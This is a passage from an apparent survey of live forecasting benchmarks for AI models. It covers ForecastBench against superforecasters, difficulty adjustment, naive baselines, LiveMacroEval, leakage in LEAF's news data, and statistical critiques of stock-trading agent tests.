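| Foresight-32B | 61.1 | 74.9 | 67.2 |

The five models' scores on data-feed questions are within a point of each other. All five were given the crowd's forecasts for the market questions, so their scores on those questions partly reflect the accuracy of the crowd's forecasts.

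AI systems caught up with the superforecasters on data-feed questions in May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only these questions. The top three came from one team, Torchcast, which combines its own models with commercial ones. The institute says language models may have a natural advantage on these questions, because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data and working out how often something usually happens.

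The questions behind the preliminary ranking provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. A system appears on the ranking once 225 data-feed questions have resolved, usually about ten days after it submits its forecasts, so nearly all the outcomes are from the same week. Murphy found an average correlation of 0.93 between daily temperatures at pairs of ForecastBench's French weather stations. Part of that comes from the seasons, which all the stations share, but a cold snap on the due date will still make "yes" the right answer almost everywhere when the question is whether it will be warmer a week later. Shares also tend to move together. A system can therefore rank high for a while because it predicted the right overall direction for one week's weather and stock market. The institute's own analysis, however, found the early rankings fairly stable, and the main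 leaderboard adds systems only after 50 days.

In July, Cassi's system became the first model to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. Market prices are harder to beat. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price and found 442 significantly worse. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

The overall score gives the two halves equal weight, as Good Judgment notes, even though far more data-feed questions have resolved. In April, the superforecasters' score came from 521 resolved data-feed questions and only 56 market questions, and the 95% interval for the market part ran from 76.3 to 85.8. With so much uncertainty, the institute's finding that several systems are "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters is weaker evidence of equal accuracy than it sounds. For Cassi, the one-sided test gave a *p*-value of 0.41, which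 is consistent with Cassi and the superforecasters being equally accurate, but also with one being somewhat better and the test being too small to detect it.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so no model from 2026 has answered the same questions as they did. Comparing the two groups' raw average scores would be misleading, because questions differ in difficulty far more than forecasters differ in skill. Murphy ran 12 versions of a forecasting system on 400 ForecastBench questions and found that differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between versions for less than 3%. The versions were fairly similar, so the second figure is lower than it would be for unrelated models, but the imbalance is still large.

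ForecastBench corrects each Brier score for the difficulty of the question:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price. If the market gave 30% and the event happened, the difficulty is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Data-feed questions have no market price, so the organisers estimate their difficulty from the scores of all the forecasters who answered them. They model each score as the sum of the forecaster's general level and the question's difficulty, and find the values that best fit all the scores.

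Adjusting Brier scores for question difficulty can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A has an average score of 0.14 on the March questions and model B has 0.17 on the June questions, where lower is better. Suppose also that the estimated difficulty was 0.13 in March and 0.18 in June, with an average of 0.16 over all rounds. A's adjusted score is then 0.14 − 0.13 + 0.16 = 0.17, and B's is 0.17 − 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.15, so B is the better forecaster.

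Estimating question difficulty requires forecasters who answered in both March and June, to distinguish hard questions from weak forecasters. The organisers therefore run a standard set of models in every round. If those models get worse as their knowledge becomes outdated, later questions will look harder than they are, and newer models will get too much credit. This bias should be small for questions about temperatures and larger for those about interest rates. The comparison with superforecasters is the most vulnerable to this bias because it relies on a chain of overlapping models going back to 2024. The institute says that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

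Comparing two forecasters only on questions that both answered avoids the problem but leaves a smaller sample. Murphy's own system scored 73.3 over two rounds, while Grok 4.20 entered only one of them and scored 70.5. Murphy's system scored 71.9 in that round, so half of its apparent 2.8-point lead came from the other round's easier questions. The remaining 1.4 points could easily be due to chance.

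### What a simple rule can score

Murphy's sample contains 40 questions from each data feed, half from the round of 26 October 2025 and half from the round of 9 November. The table shows how often the answer was yes. The last column gives the rate Murphy calculated from all of ForecastBench's questions.

| Feed | October round | November round | Both | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBnomics (French weather) | 95% | 80% | 88% | 56% |
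| FRED | 60% | 55% | 57% | 42% |
| Yahoo Finance | 20% | 45% | 33% | 58% |
| Wikipedia | 20% | 25% | 23% | 0–99%, depending on the type |
| ACLED (conflict and protest) | 25% | 0% | 13% | 0% or 23%, depending on the type |

Outcomes this lopsided can make an unskilled forecaster look skilled. If each weather question counts once, a forecast of 88% for every station would have a Brier score of 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.106. That is 67.5 on the Brier Index, several points above the best systems' scores on data-feed questions.

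But nobody could have known in October that 88% was the right number. That figure depended on the weather on two Sundays, and the stations' temperatures rise and fall together. A forecaster who used the long-run rate of 56% would have scored 54.4. For shares, forecasting the long-run rate of 58% would have scored 46.7, worse than a flat 50% forecast, because prices mostly fell after these two dates.

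The rates for Wikipedia and ACLED questions are much more dependable. Twenty of the Wikipedia questions ask whether a vaccine for some disease will exist within a few months, and all of them resolved no. Five ask whether a swimmer will still hold a world record, and all of them resolved yes. Half of the ACLED questions, 20 in total, ask whether violence or unrest in a country, such as Finland, will rise to more than ten times its usual level. All 20 resolved no, so a forecaster can get an almost perfect score on them without reading any news.

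Murphy scored a rule that uses no language model and forecasts the long-run rate for each type of question. It scored 58.3 on the data-feed questions, where an uninformed guess scores 50. Three systems had submitted live forecasts on some or all of the same questions. Grok 4.20 beat the rule by 4.7 points, which is statistically significant, Cassi's system beat it by 1.3 points, which could be chance, and Foresight-32B was 2.3 points behind. Hindsight may have raised the rule's score slightly, since Murphy says in one place that the rates come only from earlier questions and in another that they come from all of them. Even so, a leaderboard should list a rule like this next to the models, because a score of 60 is well above an uninformed guess but only slightly above the rule.

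On weather questions, Murphy's system doesn't consult a language model at all, because the model handled seasonal data badly. It uses a formula based on past readings from around the same date:

chance of a warmer day = (past readings above the threshold + 1) ÷ (past readings + 2)

The formula uses roughly 270 past readings, taken within ten days of the target's calendar date in each of about 14 years. In Mont-de-Marsan, in south-western France, the average temperature on 26 October 2025 was 11.7 °C. If 160 of 270 past readings from around 2 November were above that, the chance would be 161 ÷ 272, or 59%.

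This formula scored 59.1 on the 40 weather questions, while Cassi's live forecasts scored 51.0, hardly better than a flat 50%. The comparison is not quite fair, because Murphy ran the formula afterwards with the full day's average of 11.7 °C, which nobody could have known while the round was open. But an ordinary weather forecast for that day would have been close, and Cassi's system can search the web.

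### Hourly estimates of US economic figures

LiveMacroEval, by Zhao and colleagues, tests models' hourly estimates of sixteen US statistics, including GDP, inflation, unemployment, retail sales and housing starts. The models are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, all with web search. They begin estimating each statistic in the last week of the month it covers and stop at its official release. The main results cover figures for November 2025 to March 2026, published between 1 December and 5 May.

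Zhao and colleagues compare the models' forecasts with three other kinds. The first comes from auto-ARIMA, a simple statistical method that extends each series from its own past values. The second is the running estimates of GDP, inflation or unemployment published by five regional Federal Reserve banks. The third, and the strongest comparison, is the Bloomberg consensus, the median estimate of a panel of professional economists, which is available for all sixteen statistics.

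An average error would be hard to interpret, because a miss of 0.1 matters a great deal for inflation and not at all for thousands of new jobs. Zhao and colleagues instead weight the misses by their effect on the stock market. Share prices already reflect the consensus by the time a figure comes out, so they react mainly to the difference between the two. The score is calculated in three steps:

1. Surprise = (published figure − consensus) ÷ the typical size of a surprise for that statistic.
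2. Predicted market move = *β* × surprise, where *β* is the usual reaction of S&P 500 futures to one unit of surprise. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from past releases and fixed it before the test.
3. Score = (*C* − *M*) ÷ (*C* + *M*).

To score a model, they replace the published figure in step 1 with the model's last estimate before the release, which gives a predicted move for each release. *M* is the sum of squared differences between the predicted and actual moves, from five minutes before each release to 30 minutes after it. *C* is the same sum for the consensus, which by definition predicts no surprise and no move. A score of 0 means the model did as well as the consensus, and 1 is the maximum.

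Suppose the consensus for inflation is 3.0%, a typical surprise is 0.1 points and *β* is −0.3%. A model estimates 3.1%, which is one unit of surprise, so the predicted move is −0.3%. The published figure is 3.2%, and the market falls by 0.5%. *M* is 0.2² = 0.04, *C* is 0.5² = 0.25, and the score for this release alone is 0.72.

A perfect estimate can still score very badly. If the market had risen by 0.2% for an unrelated reason, a model that had estimated exactly 3.2% would have predicted a fall of 0.6%. *M* would be 0.64, *C* would be 0.04, and the score would be −0.88. Over hundreds of releases, these unrelated movements should roughly cancel out. But sixteen statistics over five months give at most about 80 releases, however many hourly estimates the models make.

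GPT-5 scored +0.004, level with the consensus. The other three scored somewhat lower, and the smaller Qwen3 model did no better than auto-ARIMA. GPT-5 had a slight timing advantage because it made its last estimate just before the release, while the economists could answer at any time in the final week. Still, professional consensus forecasts are notoriously hard to match, and GPT-5 did so using ordinary web search.

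Zhao and colleagues ran three tests for whether GPT-5 had copied the consensus from the internet and found no evidence that it had. The results by subject also count against copying. A model that copied the consensus would score close to zero on every subject, but the models beat the consensus on production and housing and lost to it on spending and prices. Three statistics (consumer prices, retail sales and the PCE price index) accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall. The models probably did well on housing because related data, such as mortgage applications, come out more often, so a model that checks every hour can find new information.

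One such revision came on 8 April, two days before the release of the March inflation figure. GPT-5's estimates jumped from around 2.7% to around 3%, close to the eventual figure. That day, a government report showed a larger fall in petrol stocks than expected, and the Federal Reserve published minutes that warned of higher inflation. Zhao and colleagues picked out these two events afterwards, so their role in the jump is plausible but not proven.

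The models' estimates changed to match the official figures once these came out, so a broken search tool can't explain the misses before the release. The change is also mild evidence against a leak, because a model that already had the official figures wouldn't have needed to revise its estimates.

In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues tried other set-ups with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model scored −0.080 on its own, while a team of agents, in which one did the research and another checked it independently, scored +0.020. The team's estimates were closer to the consensus. Its predicted surprises averaged 0.26 units in size, compared with 0.97 for the single model and 0.62 for the real surprises. The team also got the direction right for 54% of the figures, compared with 38% for the single model.

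Simple algebra explains why caution helps. If the market reacts exactly as predicted, a model that predicts a surprise *s* when the real one is *S* improves on the consensus by an amount proportional to

*S*² − (*S* − *s*)² = 2*Ss* − *s*²

This is positive only if *s* has the right sign and is less than twice as large as *S*. If all the predicted surprises were 0.26 and all the real ones 0.62, a model would have to predict the right direction about 60% of the time to break even. The team was right only 54% of the time, so it must have been either right on the releases that mattered more or lucky, and two months of data is too little to tell which.

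### LEAF's forecasts with news

Tan and colleagues test whether news helps language models forecast numbers. They take weather readings for ten US cities from Meteostat, electricity demand in New York, Boston and San Francisco from Grid Status, and prices of 70 shares and ten commodities from Yahoo Finance. They also use questions from Polymarket. For each target, a search agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro collects dated news items, nearly 74,000 in all before filtering. They test sixteen models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok, as well as the open Qwen and Gemma models.

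In the main numerical task, a model receives 14 days of data and forecasts the next three or seven, with or without the news. The table gives the average errors for three-day forecasts with news. Weather and electricity errors are in standard deviations of the series, and price errors are percentages. Tan and colleagues report results for five language models in each row, but the five for prices are not the same as the five for weather and electricity.

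| Target | Best language model | Worst language model | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly weather | 0.639 (Claude Opus 5) | 1.000 (Grok 4.20) | 0.693 (Chronos-2) |
| Hourly electricity demand | 0.423 (Claude Opus 5) | 0.772 (Grok 4.20) | 0.474 (Chronos-2) |
| Share prices | 2.61% (Claude Sonnet 5) | 2.87% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 2.54% (last value) |
| Commodity prices | 2.62% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 2.68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 2.54% (last value) |

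Only Claude Opus 5 beat Chronos-2 on hourly values. Chronos-2 is a newer version of the time-series model described earlier and receives no news. On prices, repeating the last value beat every language model and both time-series models. Tan and colleagues conclude that forecasting exact market prices is infeasible.

News helped much more with daily highs and lows. With news, all five language models had three-day weather errors between 0.68 and 0.83, while Chronos-2 had 1.03. Without news, the language models' errors were between 0.99 and 1.04, about the same as Chronos-2's. Many of the news items quote forecasts by the US National Weather Service, which the time-series models did not have, and this explains much of the language models' advantage. The result shows that language models can use a published forecast, but a comparison with the weather service's forecast would be fairer.

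Tan and colleagues also ask for the direction of change, but their definition makes some answers more likely than others. For weather, they compare the lowest temperature over the whole forecast period with the previous day's low, and count a change of up to 1.5 °C as neutral. The lowest of seven nights is usually colder than a single night, so "down" is the more likely answer for a seven-day forecast. This may be why Gemini 3.1 Pro, without news, got 71% right at seven days but only 49% at three days, although weather normally gets harder to predict further ahead.

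Most models that were given news correctly predicted between 37% and 42% of one-day share movements, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options. However, 42% of the outcomes that Tan and colleagues tabulate for large companies were falls. If the one-day outcomes were split in the same way, a forecaster who always answered "down" would have matched or beaten 15 of the 16 models.

The Polymarket task has a more serious problem of this kind. Tan and colleagues describe asking each model for the probability of the outcome that actually happened. A model that always answered 100% would get a perfect score, so the task rewards confidence whether or not it is justified.

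### The audit of LEAF's news

Tan and colleagues already know the outcomes when they assemble a test, so a single article with the wrong date can reveal the answer. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to predict, as of June 2025, which leader would be the first to leave office. The news it was given included an article from September, and it gave the correct answer a probability of 92%, compared with 0% without the article.

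In the 500 cases that specialists checked, the filter described earlier cut such leaks from 43 to 8. It also raised the share of items with the correct publication date from 61% to 81%. Most of the remaining wrong dates are too late, which does no harm beyond depriving the model of information. The eight leaks that remained included a midnight temperature in San Francisco, published the next day, and a report that the US government had approved certain chip sales to China, dated 24 days before the government issued the licences.

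Tan and colleagues consider a one-day leak unimportant for forecasts three or seven days ahead. A one-day leak could reveal the whole answer to a one-day share forecast, but none of the eight leaks concerned shares.

The 1.6% leak rate is also a rate per news item, and a forecast can use many items, so the share of forecasts that include a leak can be much higher. With 20 items and independent leaks, about 28% of forecasts would include at least one. Similarly, a second language model flagged only 1.5% of the search results that Murphy's system had read, but 14 of the 76 questions that used web search had at least one flagged result. Many of those results may have had no influence on the forecast.

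The specialists also found eight items that were made up or contradicted their sources. Seven were about weather, including a fire-weather warning for the Denver area that the weather service never issued. Such errors make a model's forecasts worse, so they don't inflate the scores.

### The 147% gap between old and new share data

To measure contamination, Tan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 share prices from two periods, without any news. The first period ran from January 2023 to June 2024, before the models' training cutoffs, and the second from October 2025 to April 2026. Each model predicted the direction of each share price over four horizons, choosing from three options in one version of the task and five in another. Accuracy was higher on the old data than on the new in all 16 comparisons, by an average of 147% in relative terms.

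Two of the 16 comparisons account for half of that average. When choosing from five options, Claude's accuracy on six-month forecasts was 7.9% on the new data and 68.4% on the old, a relative gain of 770%. On three-month forecasts the gain was 406%. Both gains are so large mainly because the scores on new data were far below the 20% expected from random guessing. Most mid-sized companies' shares rose or fell by more than 15%, and Claude almost never predicted such large moves. Without these two comparisons, the average gain is 84%. Overall, average accuracy was twice as high on the old data (58%) as on the new (29%).

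Some of this could have happened without any memory of the outcomes. Many technology shares rose strongly in 2023 and early 2024, so a model that tended to answer "up" would have done well on three- and six-month forecasts. But market trends can't explain Gemini's one-day forecasts, of which it got 66.9% right on the old data and 37.3% on the new. Nobody can predict the daily direction of large companies' shares that well, so Gemini had almost certainly memorized many of the prices. Claude's one-day accuracy was only slightly higher on the old data, at 44.7% compared with 37.8% on the new. Leakage evidently differs a lot between models, which the single average of 147% doesn't show.

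### Live tests of specialised models

Impermanent, TS-Arena and LiveHouse-TS apply the stricter protocol to specialised forecasting models. The models receive a series up to the present and must submit forecasts before the next values exist. This is easier than testing language models with web search, because the forecasting models take only numbers as input and can't come across the answer in an article, and because a program can collect new forecasts every day at little cost.

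### Feeds that separate good models from poor ones

A feed is useful for ranking models only if better models get clearly better scores on it. In LEAF, the worst language model's error was 83% larger than the best one's for hourly electricity demand and 57% larger for hourly weather, but only 10% larger for share prices and 2% larger for commodities. Testers would need a very large number of price forecasts to rank the models reliably.

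ForecastBench shows a similar pattern. On Murphy's sample, every method was at chance on Yahoo Finance questions, and Murphy's own system scored 49.6, slightly worse than a flat 50% forecast. It scored 53.2 on FRED questions. Interest rates and some banking figures follow trends that a model can detect, but about half of the FRED series behave like share prices. Murphy's system scored 83.0 on the Wikipedia questions, but these are also uninformative, because so many of the answers are obvious that any sensible forecaster does well.

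Weather is the most useful of ForecastBench's five feeds, since Murphy's system scored 60.8 on it and Cassi's 51.0. But that gap mostly depends on whether a system looks up past temperatures and counts them, which takes a few lines of code. A tester could raise the difficulty by using that count as the baseline instead of a flat 50%, and by asking about differences from the normal temperature for the date rather than differences between two seasons.

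Share prices are still worth including, but mainly to catch leaks.

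## Stock prediction and trading in live markets

Several live tests consist almost entirely of share-price forecasts, even though these barely separate good models from poor ones. In some, the model predicts the price itself. In others, it trades with simulated money for a few weeks and is ranked by profit.

### The case for markets and the case against

*Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026) gives several reasons to use markets as tests. As with other live data, no model can have memorized the answers, and nobody has to judge the predictions. Markets are also hard to beat because current prices reflect the views of millions of people, many of them professionals. Companies play down bad news and social media users promote shares for their own gain, so a model that still makes money must be good at weighing unreliable evidence.

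The main objection is the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect public information. Suppose Tarnwick, the invented company from earlier sections, announces record profits at 8:00, and its share opens 6% higher at 9:00. A model that reads the announcement at 9:05 and understands it perfectly is too late to profit from it. If the new price is fair, a model that misunderstands the announcement would do just as well on average, because buying at a fair price is no better than selling. A lack of profits is therefore weak evidence that a model can't read financial news, though a long record of profits would be good evidence of skill. Real markets aren't perfectly efficient, but Chen and Pu cite research showing that profits from known daily price patterns have almost vanished since the early 2000s.

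### Five tests from 2025

In *PriceSeer*, models predict closing prices. In the other four tests, they trade with simulated money: *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and Agent Market Arena, which Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe in *When Agents Trade*.

| Test | Live or replay | Markets | Length | Information supplied | Comparison |
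|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceSeer | Live, one start date | 110 US shares | 3, 5 and 10 trading days from 7 November 2025 | A year of prices; in some versions, indicators and news | None |
| StockBench | Replay | 20 large US shares | 82 trading days, March–June 2025 | Prices, company figures, recent news | Equal amounts of all 20 shares, held throughout |
| Agent Market Arena | Live | Tesla, BioMarin, Bitcoin, Ethereum | August–September 2025 | Prices and a daily news summary | Buying and holding each asset |
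| LiveTradeBench | Live | 15 US shares and funds; ten Polymarket contracts | 50 trading days, August–October 2025 | Prices, holdings, news | None in the main results |
| AI-Trader | Live | Nasdaq-100 shares; 50 large Shanghai shares; ten cryptocurrencies | 1 October–7 November 2025 (cryptocurrencies 1–14 November) | Prices and holdings; models search for the rest | An index or index fund for each market |

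In PriceSeer, six models predicted the direction of the price correctly 60% of the time at three days, 53% at five and 51% at ten. The best model's average error was 2.14% at three days, 2.53% at five and 4.30% at ten. If the shares typically moved 1.5% a day, repeating the last price would have given errors of about 2.1%, 2.7% and 3.8%, so the best model did roughly as well as a forecaster with no skill. LEAF's share forecasts had the same weakness. Giving the models real news lowered their average error at three days from 2.35% to 2.15%, but raised it at ten days from 4.82% to 5.56%, which was higher than the error with fake news (5.24%). *PriceSeer* attributes the fading effect of fake news to models learning to discount exaggerated claims, but the test had only one start date, so chance is at least as likely an explanation.

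The abstract of the StockBench paper says that most models struggled to beat buying and holding, but its results table shows that 8 of the 13 had higher returns. The best model gained 2.5%, compared with 0.4% for buying and holding. Each model's return is an average of three runs, which could differ a lot. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the standard deviation was 3.9 points, larger than the gap between the best model and buying and holding.

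Agent Market Arena combined four agent designs with five language models. An agent here is a program that collects information, consults a language model and places orders. In the designers' own table, only 23 of the 80 combinations of agent, model and asset outperformed buying and holding, and 16 of those were on BioMarin, the only asset that fell. This doesn't support their conclusion that agents "consistently outperform" buying and holding. Holding Tesla returned 46.88%, more than any agent did.

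On each asset, one of the four agent designs, HedgeFundAgent, had exactly the same return with all five models, for example −29.15% on Tesla. Qian, Peng and colleagues conclude that an agent's design matters more than its language model. These identical figures exaggerate that pattern, because either the model did not influence that agent's trades or the table contains an error.

All 21 models in LiveTradeBench made money on US shares, with returns between 1.78% and 6.25%. There is no index for comparison, so these returns could simply reflect a rising market. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 lost money, and returns ranged from +20.54% to −57.62%. The models' risk-adjusted returns in the two markets were almost unrelated. Stock returns also had almost no correlation (0.054) with the models' scores on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote on chatbots' answers.

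To test whether the models were guessing, Yu and colleagues recalculated the returns as if each decision had taken effect several days late. On Polymarket, delays lowered returns by about 2%. On shares, a two-day delay raised returns slightly, while longer delays lowered them. The drop at longer delays is hard to interpret because the published formula also removes days from both ends of the test. With a 16-day delay, only 18 of the 50 days remain, and a portfolio in a rising market earns less over 18 days than over 50 whether or not its decisions are good.

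Three of the six models tested in AI-Trader beat an index fund on US shares. MiniMax-M2 gained 9.56%, compared with 1.87% for the fund. None beat the index in Shanghai, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 beat the cryptocurrency index, losing 12.18% compared with 14.30%. DeepSeek's US result was helped by a single decision on 10 October 2025, when the Nasdaq index fell by more than 3%. The model found news of a tariff threat and cut technology shares from about 99% of its portfolio to 70%. Two weeks later, on the Shanghai exchange, it moved into banks and energy companies after reading one news report and missed a rally.

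### Six years to recognize a good trader

Markets move so much from day to day that a small advantage takes years to show. The usual test statistic for a trader's edge, the average daily gain over the comparison portfolio, is

*t* = edge × √days ÷ daily volatility

The volatility here is the standard deviation of that daily gain. By convention, a result is statistically significant at the 5% level when *t* reaches 1.96. Suppose a model has a true edge of 0.05% a day, which adds up to about 13% a year and would make any fund manager famous. If the volatility is 1%, the number of days needed is

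(1.96 × 1 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,540

or about six years of trading. Even then, the model has only a 50% chance of passing, because half the time its measured edge will be below the true one. An 80% chance would take more than twelve years. By then nobody would still be using the model.

The table gives the total lead that each trading test would need for significance if the volatility were 1% a day.

| Test | Trading days | Lead needed | Largest lead reported |
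|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Trader, US shares | 28 | 10.4 points | 7.7 points |
| Agent Market Arena, Tesla | 42 | 12.7 points | None, since holding won |
| LiveTradeBench, US shares | 50 | 13.9 points | No comparison portfolio |
| StockBench | 82 | 17.7 points | 2.1 points |

The assumed volatility of 1% is too high for StockBench, where the models and the comparison portfolio held the same 20 shares. At 0.3%, the lead would still have to be 5.3 points. For a single share such as Tesla, 1% is too low.

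MiniMax-M2's lead in AI-Trader comes closest to evidence of skill, but it was the best of six models, and picking the winner after seeing the results makes it more likely that the lead was luck. If 21 models had no skill and their results were independent, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one passed a significance test at the 5% level. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) examined trading strategies that language models had found by trying up to a hundred candidates. Some were profitable on new data, but none could be distinguished from luck after a correction for the number of attempts.

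Longer tests are common, but few are long enough to detect anything but a large edge. In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Zhang (2026) audited 91 papers on trading with language models. Of the 75 with a trading test, only six ran live or logged decisions in advance, and the median test covered 12 months. If daily volatility is 1%, a test of that length can detect only an edge of at least about 31% a year. Zhang sells research tools in this field and used language models to classify the papers, but has published the supporting quotation for every classification.

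### A hundred shares on one day

Asking about many shares at once looks like a way to collect evidence faster. But shares rise and fall together, so a hundred questions about the same day contain much less information than a hundred separate days. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation *ρ*, then *n* questions are worth

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.2, that is 100 ÷ 20.8, or about five. Adding more shares hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5.

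The formula applies fully to a model that gives the same answer for every share. If the model always predicts a rise, most of its answers will be right on a day when the market rises. A model that predicts rises for half the shares and falls for the other half is less affected by market-wide moves, because a general rise helps one half of its answers and hurts the other. But shares in the same industry also move together, so its hundred answers still provide less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

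In *PriceSeer*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was correct on 70% of 110 shares at three days, but only 46% at ten days. If the three-day outcomes were independent, the standard error would be about 5 points and the 70% score would be very strong evidence of skill. However, *PriceSeer* found that its three-day results were positively correlated across most industries. If the 110 shares were equivalent to only five independent outcomes, the standard error would be about 22 points, so 70% would be less than one standard error above chance.

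Testing the model in the earlier example, which always forecasts 52%, required about 10,000 independent questions. A test with 100 independent questions a day would collect them in 100 trading days, but if each day's questions provide only as much information as five independent ones, the test would take about eight years. Forecasts that overlap in time reduce the information further. If a test asks for ten-day forecasts every day, two made on successive days share nine of their ten days, so 50 trading days contain only five separate periods.

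Running more copies of a model doesn't solve the problem either. According to earlier research cited in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), ten agents built on the same model have the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports the same herding among agents trading real money. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents, all using the same Qwen3 model, bought the same cryptocurrency token within one hour.

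### Risk, costs and the choice of period

A ranking by return favours models that take large risks. An unskilled model that bets everything on one industry is more likely to finish first, and also more likely to finish last, than one that spreads its money. When the models tested in PriceSeer invested based on their own forecasts, GPT-5, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 put most of their money into a single industry, and this group had both the highest returns and the largest losses.

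The share of money that a model keeps in cash can also determine its rank. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, separated this effect from stock-picking with a regression:

return above cash = alpha + beta × market return above cash + style effects + error

Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. Style effects come from favouring certain kinds of shares, such as fast-growing companies or recent winners. Alpha is the return that beta and style effects don't explain, and it is attributed to stock-picking. Suppose cash earns nothing, the market gains 12%, and a portfolio has a beta of 0.5 and no style effects. The portfolio should gain 6% without any skill, so if it gains 8%, its alpha is 2%.

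Wang had six models trade 56 large US shares in replays of three periods: the rally of 2026, the decline of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, market and style effects accounted for 78% of the return. The lack of an advantage is more striking because the models may have remembered prices from 2020 and 2022. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), which used a replay of Chinese shares from 2024 to 2026, also found that market and style effects explained most of ten agents' returns.

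Wang's agents kept about half their money in cash on average, so they trailed the US market in the 2026 rally, with average gains of at most 8.1% against the market's 12.1%, and lost less than the market in 2022. StockBench's agents, by contrast, all did worse than the comparison portfolio when the market fell between January and April 2025, and better when it rose between May and August. Their ranking in one period was also a poor predictor of their ranking in the other, with GPT-OSS-120B moving from last place in the first to first place in the second.

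An agent's returns also depend on which shares it can choose from. In StockBench, Kimi-K2 lost 4.6% when it could choose from five shares, gained 3.2% with ten and 1.9% with twenty, and lost 0.5% with thirty. The list also affects the returns of the comparison portfolio. In 2020, an equal investment in each of Wang's 56 companies gained 40.1%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 17.2%. Wang had chosen companies that are large today, and many are large because their shares did well. An agent restricted to that list could beat the index by a wide margin by picking shares at random.

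Even with the same shares and dates, one run is a poor measure of a model. Pairs of Wang's runs that differed only in the random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were just 8.7 points apart.

Trading costs can eliminate an edge. If each purchase or sale costs 0.05% of its value, a model that replaces its whole portfolio every day pays 0.10% a day, twice the 0.05% edge in the earlier example. Over 50 days that comes to about 5%, more than most models earned on shares in LiveTradeBench. A model that replaces a tenth of its portfolio each day would pay only 0.5% over the same period. Ignoring costs therefore favours models that trade often, and some trade far more than others. In AI-Trader's US test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about five times as many trades as Qwen3-Max.

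StockBench includes no trading costs, and neither do the published return formulas of LiveTradeBench and Agent Market Arena. In Zhang's audit, 51% of the trading tests deducted no costs, and only 9% estimated them from data. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) changed only how a simulated market carried out orders, keeping the agents and prices fixed. This often changed the ranking when there were two assets, but the rankings agreed better when there were more.

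### Larger tests from 2026

The best evidence that a language model can pick shares comes from Chen and Pu. From April 2025, they asked a model with web search to score about 1,000 large US companies from −5 to 5 before each trading day. A portfolio of the 20 highest-ranked shares, weighted by company size, gained about 50% in nine months, while the index gained 26%. After adjustment for market and style effects, the portfolio's alpha was 0.184% a day (*t* = 2.46). Nine months were enough to detect an alpha this large, which could become statistically significant in under six months at a daily volatility of 1%.

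The alpha is also implausibly large, at about 46% a year, and appeared only at the top of the ranking. The lowest-ranked shares did no worse than the market, and the advantage shrank quickly when the portfolio included more than 20 shares. Chen and Pu suggest that good news is clearer than bad news because companies obscure the bad. That is possible, but the choice of 20 shares may also have been lucky, and a few giant companies can dominate a portfolio weighted by size. Chen and Pu estimate trading costs at less than 10% of the alpha. If the whole portfolio changed every day at 0.05% per trade, costs would take more than half of the alpha, though they would be much lower if most shares stayed in the top 20. The project continues to publish results, so others can test the claim on later months.

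Barton and colleagues built the two trading systems they report on and had reason to want good results, but they found no sign that the agents in either system could predict prices. In the first, customers funded 3,505 accounts with real cryptocurrency for 21 days. The median account lost about half its value, in a market that charged 2.3% per trade. In the second, which used mostly simulated money between June and August 2026, agents made a profit on 41% of their completed trades over the last four days measured, against 50% for human traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, so it may favour successful traders. Fees don't explain the agents' losses, since the fleet would have lost $148,000 by late July even without them.

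Barton and colleagues gave leading models 416 recorded trading situations and found no significant difference in the quality of the models' decisions. *LiveOption* (2026), which tests options trading, reports that typical returns were negative in every task. In its test of trading around company earnings, only the largest gap between models remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

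Grading individual decisions provides more evidence than a single return. Wang compared each of 9,101 purchases and sales with the same trade in a random share from the same industry on the same day, which removes most of the price movement that shares have in common. The average run ranked at the 54th percentile of these random alternatives, while runs without skill would average the 50th. Seven of the 91 runs were in the top 5% and six in the bottom 5%. The shares the agents sold then beat the market by an average of 0.32% over the next five days, so the agents tended to sell too early.

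*AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) checks the reasoning behind models' trades. In a live test of 13 models on Chinese shares, it checked whether each trade was supported by the available evidence, matched the account's holdings and agreed with the model's report of it. About 73% of 1,070 trading points failed at least one check, most often for lack of evidence. These checks don't require six years of results, but they can't show whether a model will make money.

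## Ways a live test can still leak answers

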